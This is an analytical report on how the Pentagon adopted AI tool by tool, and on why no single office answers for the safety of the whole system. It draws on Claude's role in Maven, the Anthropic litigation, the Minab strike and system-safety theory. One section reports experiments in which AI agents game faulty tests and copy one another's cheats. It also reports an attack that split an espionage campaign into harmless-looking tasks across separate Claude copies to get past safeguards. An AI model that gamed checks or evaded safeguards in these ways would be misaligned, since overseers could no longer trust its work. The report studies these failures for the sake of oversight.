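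Claude did not need its own programme or budget line because it came as part of a product the Pentagon already licensed. Several offices approved parts of the arrangement. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In June 2025 GSA and the department authorised Claude for sensitive but unclassified work in the cloud. In July the CDAO signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic. Before each new version of Claude went into use, the department and cloud companies tested its security and compared its answers with people's. The court took these facts from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute.

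The offices had thus checked a company, a cloud service and a model. CSIS's history of the Smart System does not identify anyone who decided that a language model should help choose targets, or who compared targeting with and without one. Anthropic could not have made that comparison, because after supplying the model to the department or its main contractors, it had no access to the model and could not see what users typed into it.

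Anthropic's conditions came in the same way, through the companies that ran Claude for the Pentagon. Those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. So an agreement between two of the military's suppliers restricted what it could do with its targeting software. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restriction. For more than a year, while the department cleared Anthropic and expanded its use of Claude, officials raised no security concern about the policy.

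### Every service has its own chatbot

Office chatbots spread with less money and less secrecy. In June 2024 the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that its research laboratory had built for the military's unclassified network. The Army set up its own workspace based on a commercial product from Ask Sage, and its AI centre built another tool, CamoGPT. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, citing concerns about data security, although Air Force officials had judged it safe enough for their own staff. Soldiers who had come to rely on NIPRGPT lost access.

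Each service paid for its own tools and answered for its own network, so each decision was reasonable for the office that made it. But taxpayers paid for several similar tools, and nobody had to settle whether the Army's worry about NIPRGPT was justified. If it was, airmen were at risk, and if it wasn't, soldiers had lost a useful tool.

Some staff used tools that no office had approved. In early 2025 news broke that defence employees had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on military computers, which stayed connected to Chinese servers for several days. In *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, Stiles and Netessine (2025) regard this as the moment when the Pentagon could no longer ignore how widely its staff might use such tools. One service already had an approved chatbot, NIPRGPT, which was about seven months old, but this had not been enough to prevent the use of DeepSeek.

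Stiles and Netessine estimate that generative AI could raise the output of the department's military and civilian staff by as much as 17%. They based this figure on government, academic and industry sources, not on measured results from military chatbots. They also reviewed public information on six areas of military work in 2025 and found that adoption was in progress in five, including intelligence and logistics, but was "disparate or informal" among senior commands.

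In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to the whole department, beginning with Google's Gemini. The Air Force planned to close NIPRGPT by the end of that month. A shared platform removes some of the duplication and gives the department a single place to test a model, set its terms or switch it off. It also requires officials to agree on those terms.

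### The quarrel with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department had not needed a common position on these limits while its offices bought Claude through separate contracts, but it needed one for a shared platform.

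On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the lawful-use clause. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept. He said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, a label designed to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

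Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. US forces attacked Iran the next day, using Claude through the Smart System.

The government's case is about who decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that it had asked for a role in approving uses. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon phoned for permission. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more narrowly that a supplier able to withhold or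 change access to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also said it could not switch off or alter a model once the military was running it. The government now concedes that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

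This concession weakens the sabotage argument, but part of the narrower one still holds. A company that cannot reach a deployed model can still refuse to supply the next version, and the military wants new versions within 30 days of release. A model can also disrupt work without anyone intending it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

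### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

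On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. The two rulings concern separate laws, so both can stand for now, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military contracts.

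On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

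### Taking the model out

Whatever the courts decide, the ban tested how easily the government could remove one model. Removal was quick on shared chatbot platforms, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi as soon as the president announced the ban. It took longer where other products or services relied on Claude. State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic where it was a subcontractor. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services asked employees to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. The department was disabling the model at around the same time.

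Some offices were moving in the other direction. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes officials defending the ban in May while looking for ways to adopt Mythos. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear the company. Another explanation is that offices had different needs and did not coordinate, as when they first acquired Claude.

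Replacing Claude was hardest for the Pentagon, because it was the only leading language model in the classified systems that Maven used. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said, adding that connecting another model to classified networks takes a lot of work. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in the Smart System. Palantir says its software works with many models, but switching also means testing the new model with everything that relied on the old one.

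Having more suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to hold up the military, but each approved model needs testing. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not added evaluators, computing infrastructure or legal staff to match. In June, a presidential memorandum required agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. Kane and Chaudhry have doubts about private firms setting military policy, but they criticise this rule for favouring the suppliers that impose the fewest limits when the Pentagon cannot reliably check what any of them provide.

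### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Kane and Chaudhry put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iran's state broadcaster puts it at 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

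The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but delayed a separate intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September the Iranian broadcaster Press TV attributed harsh findings to the inquiry in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab school* (2026), citing officials involved in the investigation. Press TV speaks for a government that was at war with the United States, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the account. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the department had still not released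 its findings by 26 November.

The cause is unproven. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of how the Pentagon tests AI, think the evidence so far points to wider failures in US targeting, including old intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than a specific AI error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. His uncertainty fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model.

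The supplier statements could all be true and still leave the main question open. If the target data listed the school as a military site, the Smart System could have displayed the entry correctly, an analyst could have confirmed that the building was where the data placed it, and the missile could have hit the target the commander approved. Palantir's software would have worked, but the data would have been out of date, perhaps because nobody had the job of removing old entries before faster software brought more of them to commanders. If officers did ignore warnings, somebody knew enough to prevent the strike but lacked the authority to stop it.

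## Why can parts that each pass a test make an unsafe whole?

If every part of the targeting system did work as specified at Minab, the strike would resemble a kind of accident that safety engineers know well. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies such accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that testing the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

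### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often confuse. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison. An operator who breaks a rule is unreliable in this sense, but may prevent an accident if the rule is wrong for the situation.

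Her clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs triggered false signals in its sensors when they unfolded during the descent. This was normal, but the programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines and the lander fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their requirements.

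The software was faulty in the sense that a better specification would have made it ignore early signals, but only someone thinking about the legs and the engines together would have known to add that requirement.

Organisations can fail in the same way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep. The first officer, who normally stayed to check, had gone to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no warning light. Water poured onto the car deck, which had no dividers because an open deck made loading easier. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

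According to Leveson, the people who planned the ship, the harbour, the timetable and the cargo each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but did not know how those decisions would combine. She warns that such decentralised decisions can cause major accidents. Organisations that adopt AI piecemeal make decisions in much the same way.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and an accurate model of how it works. The ferry's captain had the authority to stay in port, but he believed that the doors were shut, and nothing in the wheelhouse showed that they were open. An owner of an AI system would likewise need more than authority, money and reports from each tool, because the reports might not show how the tools affect one another.

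Leveson's theory is better at explaining accidents than predicting them. After almost any disaster, an investigator can find a control that would have prevented it, but investigators seldom study systems that lacked the same control and had no accident. She does describe a success, the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

### How the US military handles hazards

The US military has had rules for this problem for decades. The current version is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. It requires a programme's manager and contractor to list the hazards, rate them, reduce them, check that the reductions work and keep the list current as long as the system is in service. Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, an authorised official must formally accept the remaining risk.

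The rating combines severity with probability. A hazard that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is "catastrophic". The risk of such an accident is high if it is likely to happen at some point in an item's life, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if the chance is below about one in a million. A representative of the users must agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. A separate instruction determines which officials may accept which risks. According to NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the standard, this depends on the level of risk and on whether one service or several run the programme.

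The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from past records, as they can for a bolt. It instead classifies software by how much control it has and what else could stop an accident. Software that acts on its own where lives are at stake needs the most demanding checks, including analysis of its code. Software that informs a critical decision needs somewhat less checking, provided that several independent safeguards are also in place.

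Decision-support systems produce findings or recommendations, and a person formally decides. Under this rule, if the people checking the recommendations become too busy to check properly, the safeguards weaken and the software arguably belongs in a stricter category, even though its code hasn't changed. The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, from removing the hazard altogether down to procedures and training. When people could die, it discourages relying only on procedures and training, such as an instruction to check every target before a strike.

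MIL-STD-882E helps oversight because an official has to accept the risk and the record has to be kept. But it applies only where a contract or a request for bids requires it, and it is organised around a programme. It includes an optional analysis for "systems of systems", in which a contractor looks for hazards that exist only because systems are connected, treats people as part of the arrangement, and traces each hazard to the data and interfaces involved. The buyer has to order this analysis by number and specify which systems make up the whole. An office buying one tool has little reason to pay for a study of everyone else's, and may not know what its tool will later connect to.

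The Department of Defense has been revising the standard slowly. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a September 2023 amendment that added harm to civilians to the concerns designers must consider. The plan behind the amendment gave examples such as weapons that a crew can abort after launch, but the ability to abort does not help if the software has chosen the wrong building. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force (2026) still based a safety rule for one of its test centres on the 2012 edition.

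Some of what the 2012 text relies on has since changed. For equipment going to troops, the text defines the users' representative as a body designated under the joint requirements system, which Hegseth abolished. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, records a replacement for that system in January 2026 and a revision of the instruction on risk acceptance in April.

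*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that military AI should have to meet the kind of risk threshold that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War. One of those engineers, Chauncey Starr, proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people. This gives overseers a firm limit to enforce, but applying it requires a credible estimate of how often the system will fail, which MIL-STD-882E treats as unavailable for software.

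### Four ways to fail

Parts that pass their own tests can fail together in at least four ways:

- **Mismatched assumptions.** One part produces a signal that another part misreads, as happened on the Mars lander.
- **Shared errors.** Two parts rely on the same bad data, so each seems to confirm the other.
- **Changed tempo.** Work arrives faster than a check can handle, although the check worked at the old speed.
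- **No one watching the joins.** Everyone looks after a part, and a hazard between parts has no one to notice it.

An example with invented numbers shows how tempo can do damage even when no component changes. A detector labels objects in aerial images, and a database check looks up whether each site is protected, as a hospital would be. Each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so both are right for 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of items. The other 9.75%, about 98 in every 1,000, contain an error.

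A reviewer with enough time catches 80% of those errors, leaving about 20 bad items in 1,000. When rushed, the same reviewer catches 20% and leaves 78. The number of bad items has quadrupled, but a new test of the detector or the database would still give 95%.

Parts can also be unsafe together because they share errors. Suppose the second check answers the same question as the first, so that a bad item gets through only if both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 2.5 times in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.05). If both draw on the same old map and always make the same mistakes, both are wrong 50 times in 1,000. Each check still scores 95% on its own, and a busy reviewer could easily be reassured by their perfect agreement.

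### How fast is too fast?

Maven's reported pace of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds. These are not review times, because several people can review different targets at once. If each target needed ten minutes of review (another invented figure), 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work a day. A cell of 20 people could just about do that if they did nothing else for a full shift. At 5,000 targets, the job would need more than 100 people.

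According to Kane and Chaudhry, US targeting doctrine calls for those people to positively identify the target, weigh the estimated harm to civilians against military need, and complete a legal review before a commander approves the strike. They add that intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

The best-known report of rushed review is an investigation by the magazine *+972*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, into the Israeli system Lavender in Gaza. It reported that Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

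Reviewers can also be worn down by things other than speed. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, a government technology office, argues in Military Times that someone whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention fades and skills decline. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators learned to press a key and continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They did the same when there was a real malfunction. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three died. The case shows that operators can learn to ignore a warning that is usually meaningless, but the Therac-25 also had serious software faults, so it was not a case of sound parts in a bad arrangement.

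The worked example depends on how far a reviewer's catch rate falls under pressure, and no public figure exists for Maven. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to measure how carefully operators check the software at the speed of a real campaign.

### The Patriot and the 737 MAX

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust the system's output. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated and found, in Kane and Chaudhry's summary, that the operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding. The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person could be fatal, but the sky over Iraq was full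 of friendly aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from US agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and information about it was scattered across many documents, which made it hard for the regulator to see what MCAS as a whole would do.

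These inquiries are strong evidence that checking parts can miss a dangerous interaction, but weaker evidence about piecemeal adoption, because neither system was assembled from tools bought by separate offices. One company designed the 737 MAX, and the Patriot was an established weapon with decades of testing behind it, so a single programme does not guarantee that someone will examine the whole. Boeing was also rushing to match a rival's aircraft, which fits the common-cause claim that haste weakens oversight however an organisation is arranged.

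The comparison with AI is loose in other ways too. MCAS moved the aircraft's controls itself, whereas a person formally approves each target that Maven suggests. Both older systems followed fixed rules that investigators could reconstruct afterwards. A language model has no complete specification, and its supplier may replace it within months, so it is much harder to say that the model met its requirements. Air crashes are also always noticed, while investigators may never learn of a strike on the wrong building.

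### When AI agents learn to cheat from each other

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

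In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the label, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

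Catching the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

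Most of these agents would have passed if tested individually. The danger came from a shared record and a flawed check, neither of which would appear in a test of one agent. An organisation creates a similar record when it lets agents from several suppliers build on a shared store of accepted work.

These results shouldn't be generalised too far, because all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of component still matters a great deal. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

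Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat. According to the technology site tbreak, researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes, complained and refused to continue. They had the information that an owner needs but no authority, and Vaid observes that they had no tools to stop the spread.

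People can also deliberately exploit the fact that parts are tested separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that had one copy of Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave the tasks to other copies. A safeguard that examined each request separately could detect little sign of harm.

### The people who join the parts

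If the hazards lie between components, the people who connect the components are well placed to find those hazards. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht argue in *Integrators at war* (2026) that these people carry a neglected share of the responsibility. Debates about military AI concentrate on the developers who build a system and the users who act on its output. The article points out that the summary of NATO's AI strategy repeatedly discusses developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

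Müller and colleagues count lawyers, project managers and specialists in how people use machines as integrators, along with engineers. Integrators have to tell developers how soldiers will use a tool and make sure that users understand what its output means. The article is about decisions to go to war, but any organisation that connects AI to its existing procedures has to do the same work.

One example from Müller and colleagues did not involve AI. In 2025 senior US officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen in a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. An official's phone had stored the journalist's number under someone else's name after an automatic contact suggestion. Signal's encryption worked, and nobody hacked anything. Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have spotted the danger. They may be right, but the officials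 chose the app themselves, and integrators cannot check a tool they are never asked to review. The same problem arises when staff use AI tools without their organisation's approval.

According to the article, AI is also harder to integrate than earlier technology because its failures can be harder to detect. If an enemy breaks a code, reads the messages and acts on them, the code's users may eventually find out, but if AI gives poor advice about whether to start a war, nobody can rerun history without that advice. Integrators therefore cannot rely on failures to show them what to fix.

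There is a persuasive case for giving integrators more responsibility for finding and reporting hazards. The case for making them responsible for stopping hazards is much weaker, because they cannot order a unit to switch a tool off. If the integrator is a contractor that earns money from connecting more tools, it also has a reason to play down the hazards. Giving integrators responsibility without authority could let everyone else blame them for hazards they had no power to stop.

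### When clean boundaries help

The containment claim is a good reply to these concerns when each part has a clear job and few connections to the others. The theory behind it draws heavily on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others.

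Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's diagnosis but think he was too pessimistic. Adding backup devices can make a system more complicated and more dangerous. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards and loosen the connections between parts.

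Air traffic control is their main example. It divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and strictly limits how controllers hand an aircraft from one to the next. Large gaps between aircraft give a controller time to correct a mistake. This is good evidence for the containment claim, and Vaid provides some more. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat passed only written notes to a fresh agent, the fresh agent cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate without such exposure. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

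But buying tools separately does not by itself create such boundaries. Planners designed the sectors of the sky with the whole system in mind. Two offices can have separate budgets, contracts and managers while their tools read the same database or run on the same language model. Faults stay contained when someone has decided what may pass between the parts, an operator can disconnect one part without stopping the others, and there is enough time to notice a problem before it spreads.

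Each of these conditions involves a trade-off. Dulac and colleagues note that designers often couple systems tightly to make them more capable and efficient, just as the ferry's open deck made it quicker to load. Armed forces want shared data and faster decisions for similar reasons. An army could keep its targeting tools separate and have analysts compare the results, but it would find fewer targets in a day.

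Time is the hardest condition to preserve in a war. Researchers have praised aircraft carriers for running dangerous operations reliably, but Dulac and colleagues point out that those researchers observed the ships in peacetime, when a crew could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In combat, crews have to weigh landing aircraft safely against the needs of the campaign. Similarly, an analyst who can set aside a doubtful target during an exercise may not have time to do that in a war, with thousands more targets waiting.

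## Who in the Pentagon answers for the safety of AI as a whole?

Reviewer overload is a problem with the whole review system, so noticing it takes someone who can see all of it. At DOD, at least seven officials or offices check some part of an AI system before or during its use. Several can stop a purchase, a piece of software or a strike. Nobody below the defence secretary and the deputy secretary has authority over all of them, and those two also run the rest of the department.

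Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the rules on autonomous weapons as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a revised edition, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. The table lists the directive's two reviews, one by senior officials and one by lawyers, alongside the other main checks.

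| Who checks | What they check | When | Power to stop | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule, performance and known hazards of one programme | Throughout the programme | Can delay or change the product | Other programmes' tools, and uses that nobody planned |
| Authorising official | Security of software on a network | Before the software runs, and after major changes | Can refuse or withdraw approval | Whether the output is right, and who relies on it |
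| Operational test office | Whether a system works for typical users in realistic conditions | Before full production, and after some changes | Approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, and reports to the secretary and Congress | Most small software purchases |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, risk of failure and testing in autonomous weapons | Before formal development, and again before troops get the weapon | Any of three officials can refuse, but the deputy secretary can waive the review | Software that is not a weapon, and weapons whose targets a person selects |
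| Legal review of weapons | Whether a weapon is lawful | Before purchase or modification | An adverse opinion should end support for the weapon | Software that is not a weapon, and the lawfulness of each strike |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) | AI policy, guidance and testing methods | Continuously | Can stop tools the office runs, but mostly advises the services | How each service carries out the guidance |
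| Commander | A particular strike or use | During operations | Can refuse the strike or stop using the tool | How the software reached its recommendation |

### Where a ranking tool would fall

These checks help least with decision-support systems. For example, an army corps might already use software that displays possible targets when the supplier adds a language model that ranks them. Claude was added to the Maven Smart System in a similar way.

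The programme manager can test the ranking against the requirement, if one was written. The authorising official checks whether the model leaks data or lets intruders in. The operational test office concentrates on major programmes and others it has singled out, so it probably never sees the model. The weapons lawyers don't review it because it isn't a weapon. The CDAO may have published advice on testing such models, but the programme manager may not have followed it. The commander then sees a ranked list and decides whether to strike.

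A model might rank a building highly as a target because an old database still lists it as a barracks, even if every official did their job properly. To find the error, someone would have to trace the database entry through the model to the commander's screen, and none of these officials is required to do that.

There is a serious case that the commander answers for the safety of AI, since military law and custom already make commanders responsible for the force they use. A commander can refuse a strike or order staff to stop using the tool, and in an emergency this power matters more than any policy office's advice. But answering for safety also requires information and money. A commander who sees only the list cannot tell that the database is old, and another office controls the money to correct it. A faster tool also puts commanders under more pressure than anyone else.

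The chief information officer, who sets the department's rules for network security, also approves some rules on AI. In August 2026 that officer, Kirsten Davies, approved guidance on using AI to write software, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Such guidance can make each application safer, but the barracks error would remain even if the code were perfect.

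### What Directive 3000.09 would ask

The senior review is the most demanding check in the table. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, the department's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The officials need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review as well.

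Before troops get the weapon, the three review it again, with the acquisition chief taking the research chief's place. By then trained operators must have shown that they understand the weapon's limits and can switch it off. Someone must also be watching for changes in its surroundings, the data it receives and how people use it. If the algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

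Much of this would suit a targeting tool like the one in the example. A duty to watch for changes in data and use might have exposed the old database. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected but may point out and rank possible targets. These weapons need testing and a legal review, but not the three officials' approval.

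The same software function can fall under different rules depending on where an office installs it. Software that ranks targets inside a missile launcher is part of a weapon, but software that ranks them on a laptop at headquarters may not be. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment, people and services they need, so a lawyer could argue that a targeting platform is related equipment. A programme office in a hurry has good reason to argue that it isn't.

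The directive also exempts some weapons that do choose their own targets, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles and other objects arriving too fast for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, although Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Testing rules still apply to the exempt weapons.

It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review. Soon after the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense highlighted a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet been through it. If so, either no proposed weapon had been both lethal and autonomous enough to require it, or officials had waived the requirement, which the deputy secretary may do in cases of "urgent military need". Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires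 the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. But these reports would not cover systems that officials had decided were not weapons.

### Will the 2026 update close the gap?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement.

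The memorandum calls for an updated directive that respects the chain of command and fits a policy of faster adoption, but it does not require the Pentagon to include decision-support systems. The Pentagon could therefore follow the president's order and still leave targeting software out of the directive.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly that the existing definitions need an update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new text would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might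 endanger US troops.

The CSIS proposal has the advantage of basing review on a system's influence over the decision to strike, not on the hardware, but its scope is hard to limit. Weather forecasts, maps, intelligence summaries and staff spreadsheets all influence strikes. Three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon could not seriously review each of them, and would end up signing whatever their staff put in front of them. A less ambitious change would treat targeting software like semi-autonomous weapons, which already require realistic testing, a legal review and new tests after changes, but not senior approval. Reviews would still cover one system at a time, and reviewers would have to decide whether the database, the ranking model and the screen are one system or three.

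The directive is department policy, not law, so a future secretary can rewrite it. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI, may also be able to set parts of it aside.

### Fewer testers

Directive 3000.09 gives the operational test office duties both before and after a weapon enters service. The office's director sets standards for the data that programmes must keep collecting, and can call for new tests when a software change gives the weapon a new way of operating.

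In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, arguing that it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cut reduced its government staff by roughly half, from about 94 to 46. Accounts that put the cut at nearly three-quarters appear to include the contractors who had supported the office. If contractors had been doing much of the analysis, the larger figure may be the better guide to how much work the office can do.

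The services have their own testers, who run most of the trials. The cut reduced the capacity to check those trials from outside the service that wants the product. The loss is harder to measure for AI tools, because the office never looked at most of them. Still, if the department decided to treat targeting software like a weapon, it would be giving new work to an office that had just lost half its staff.

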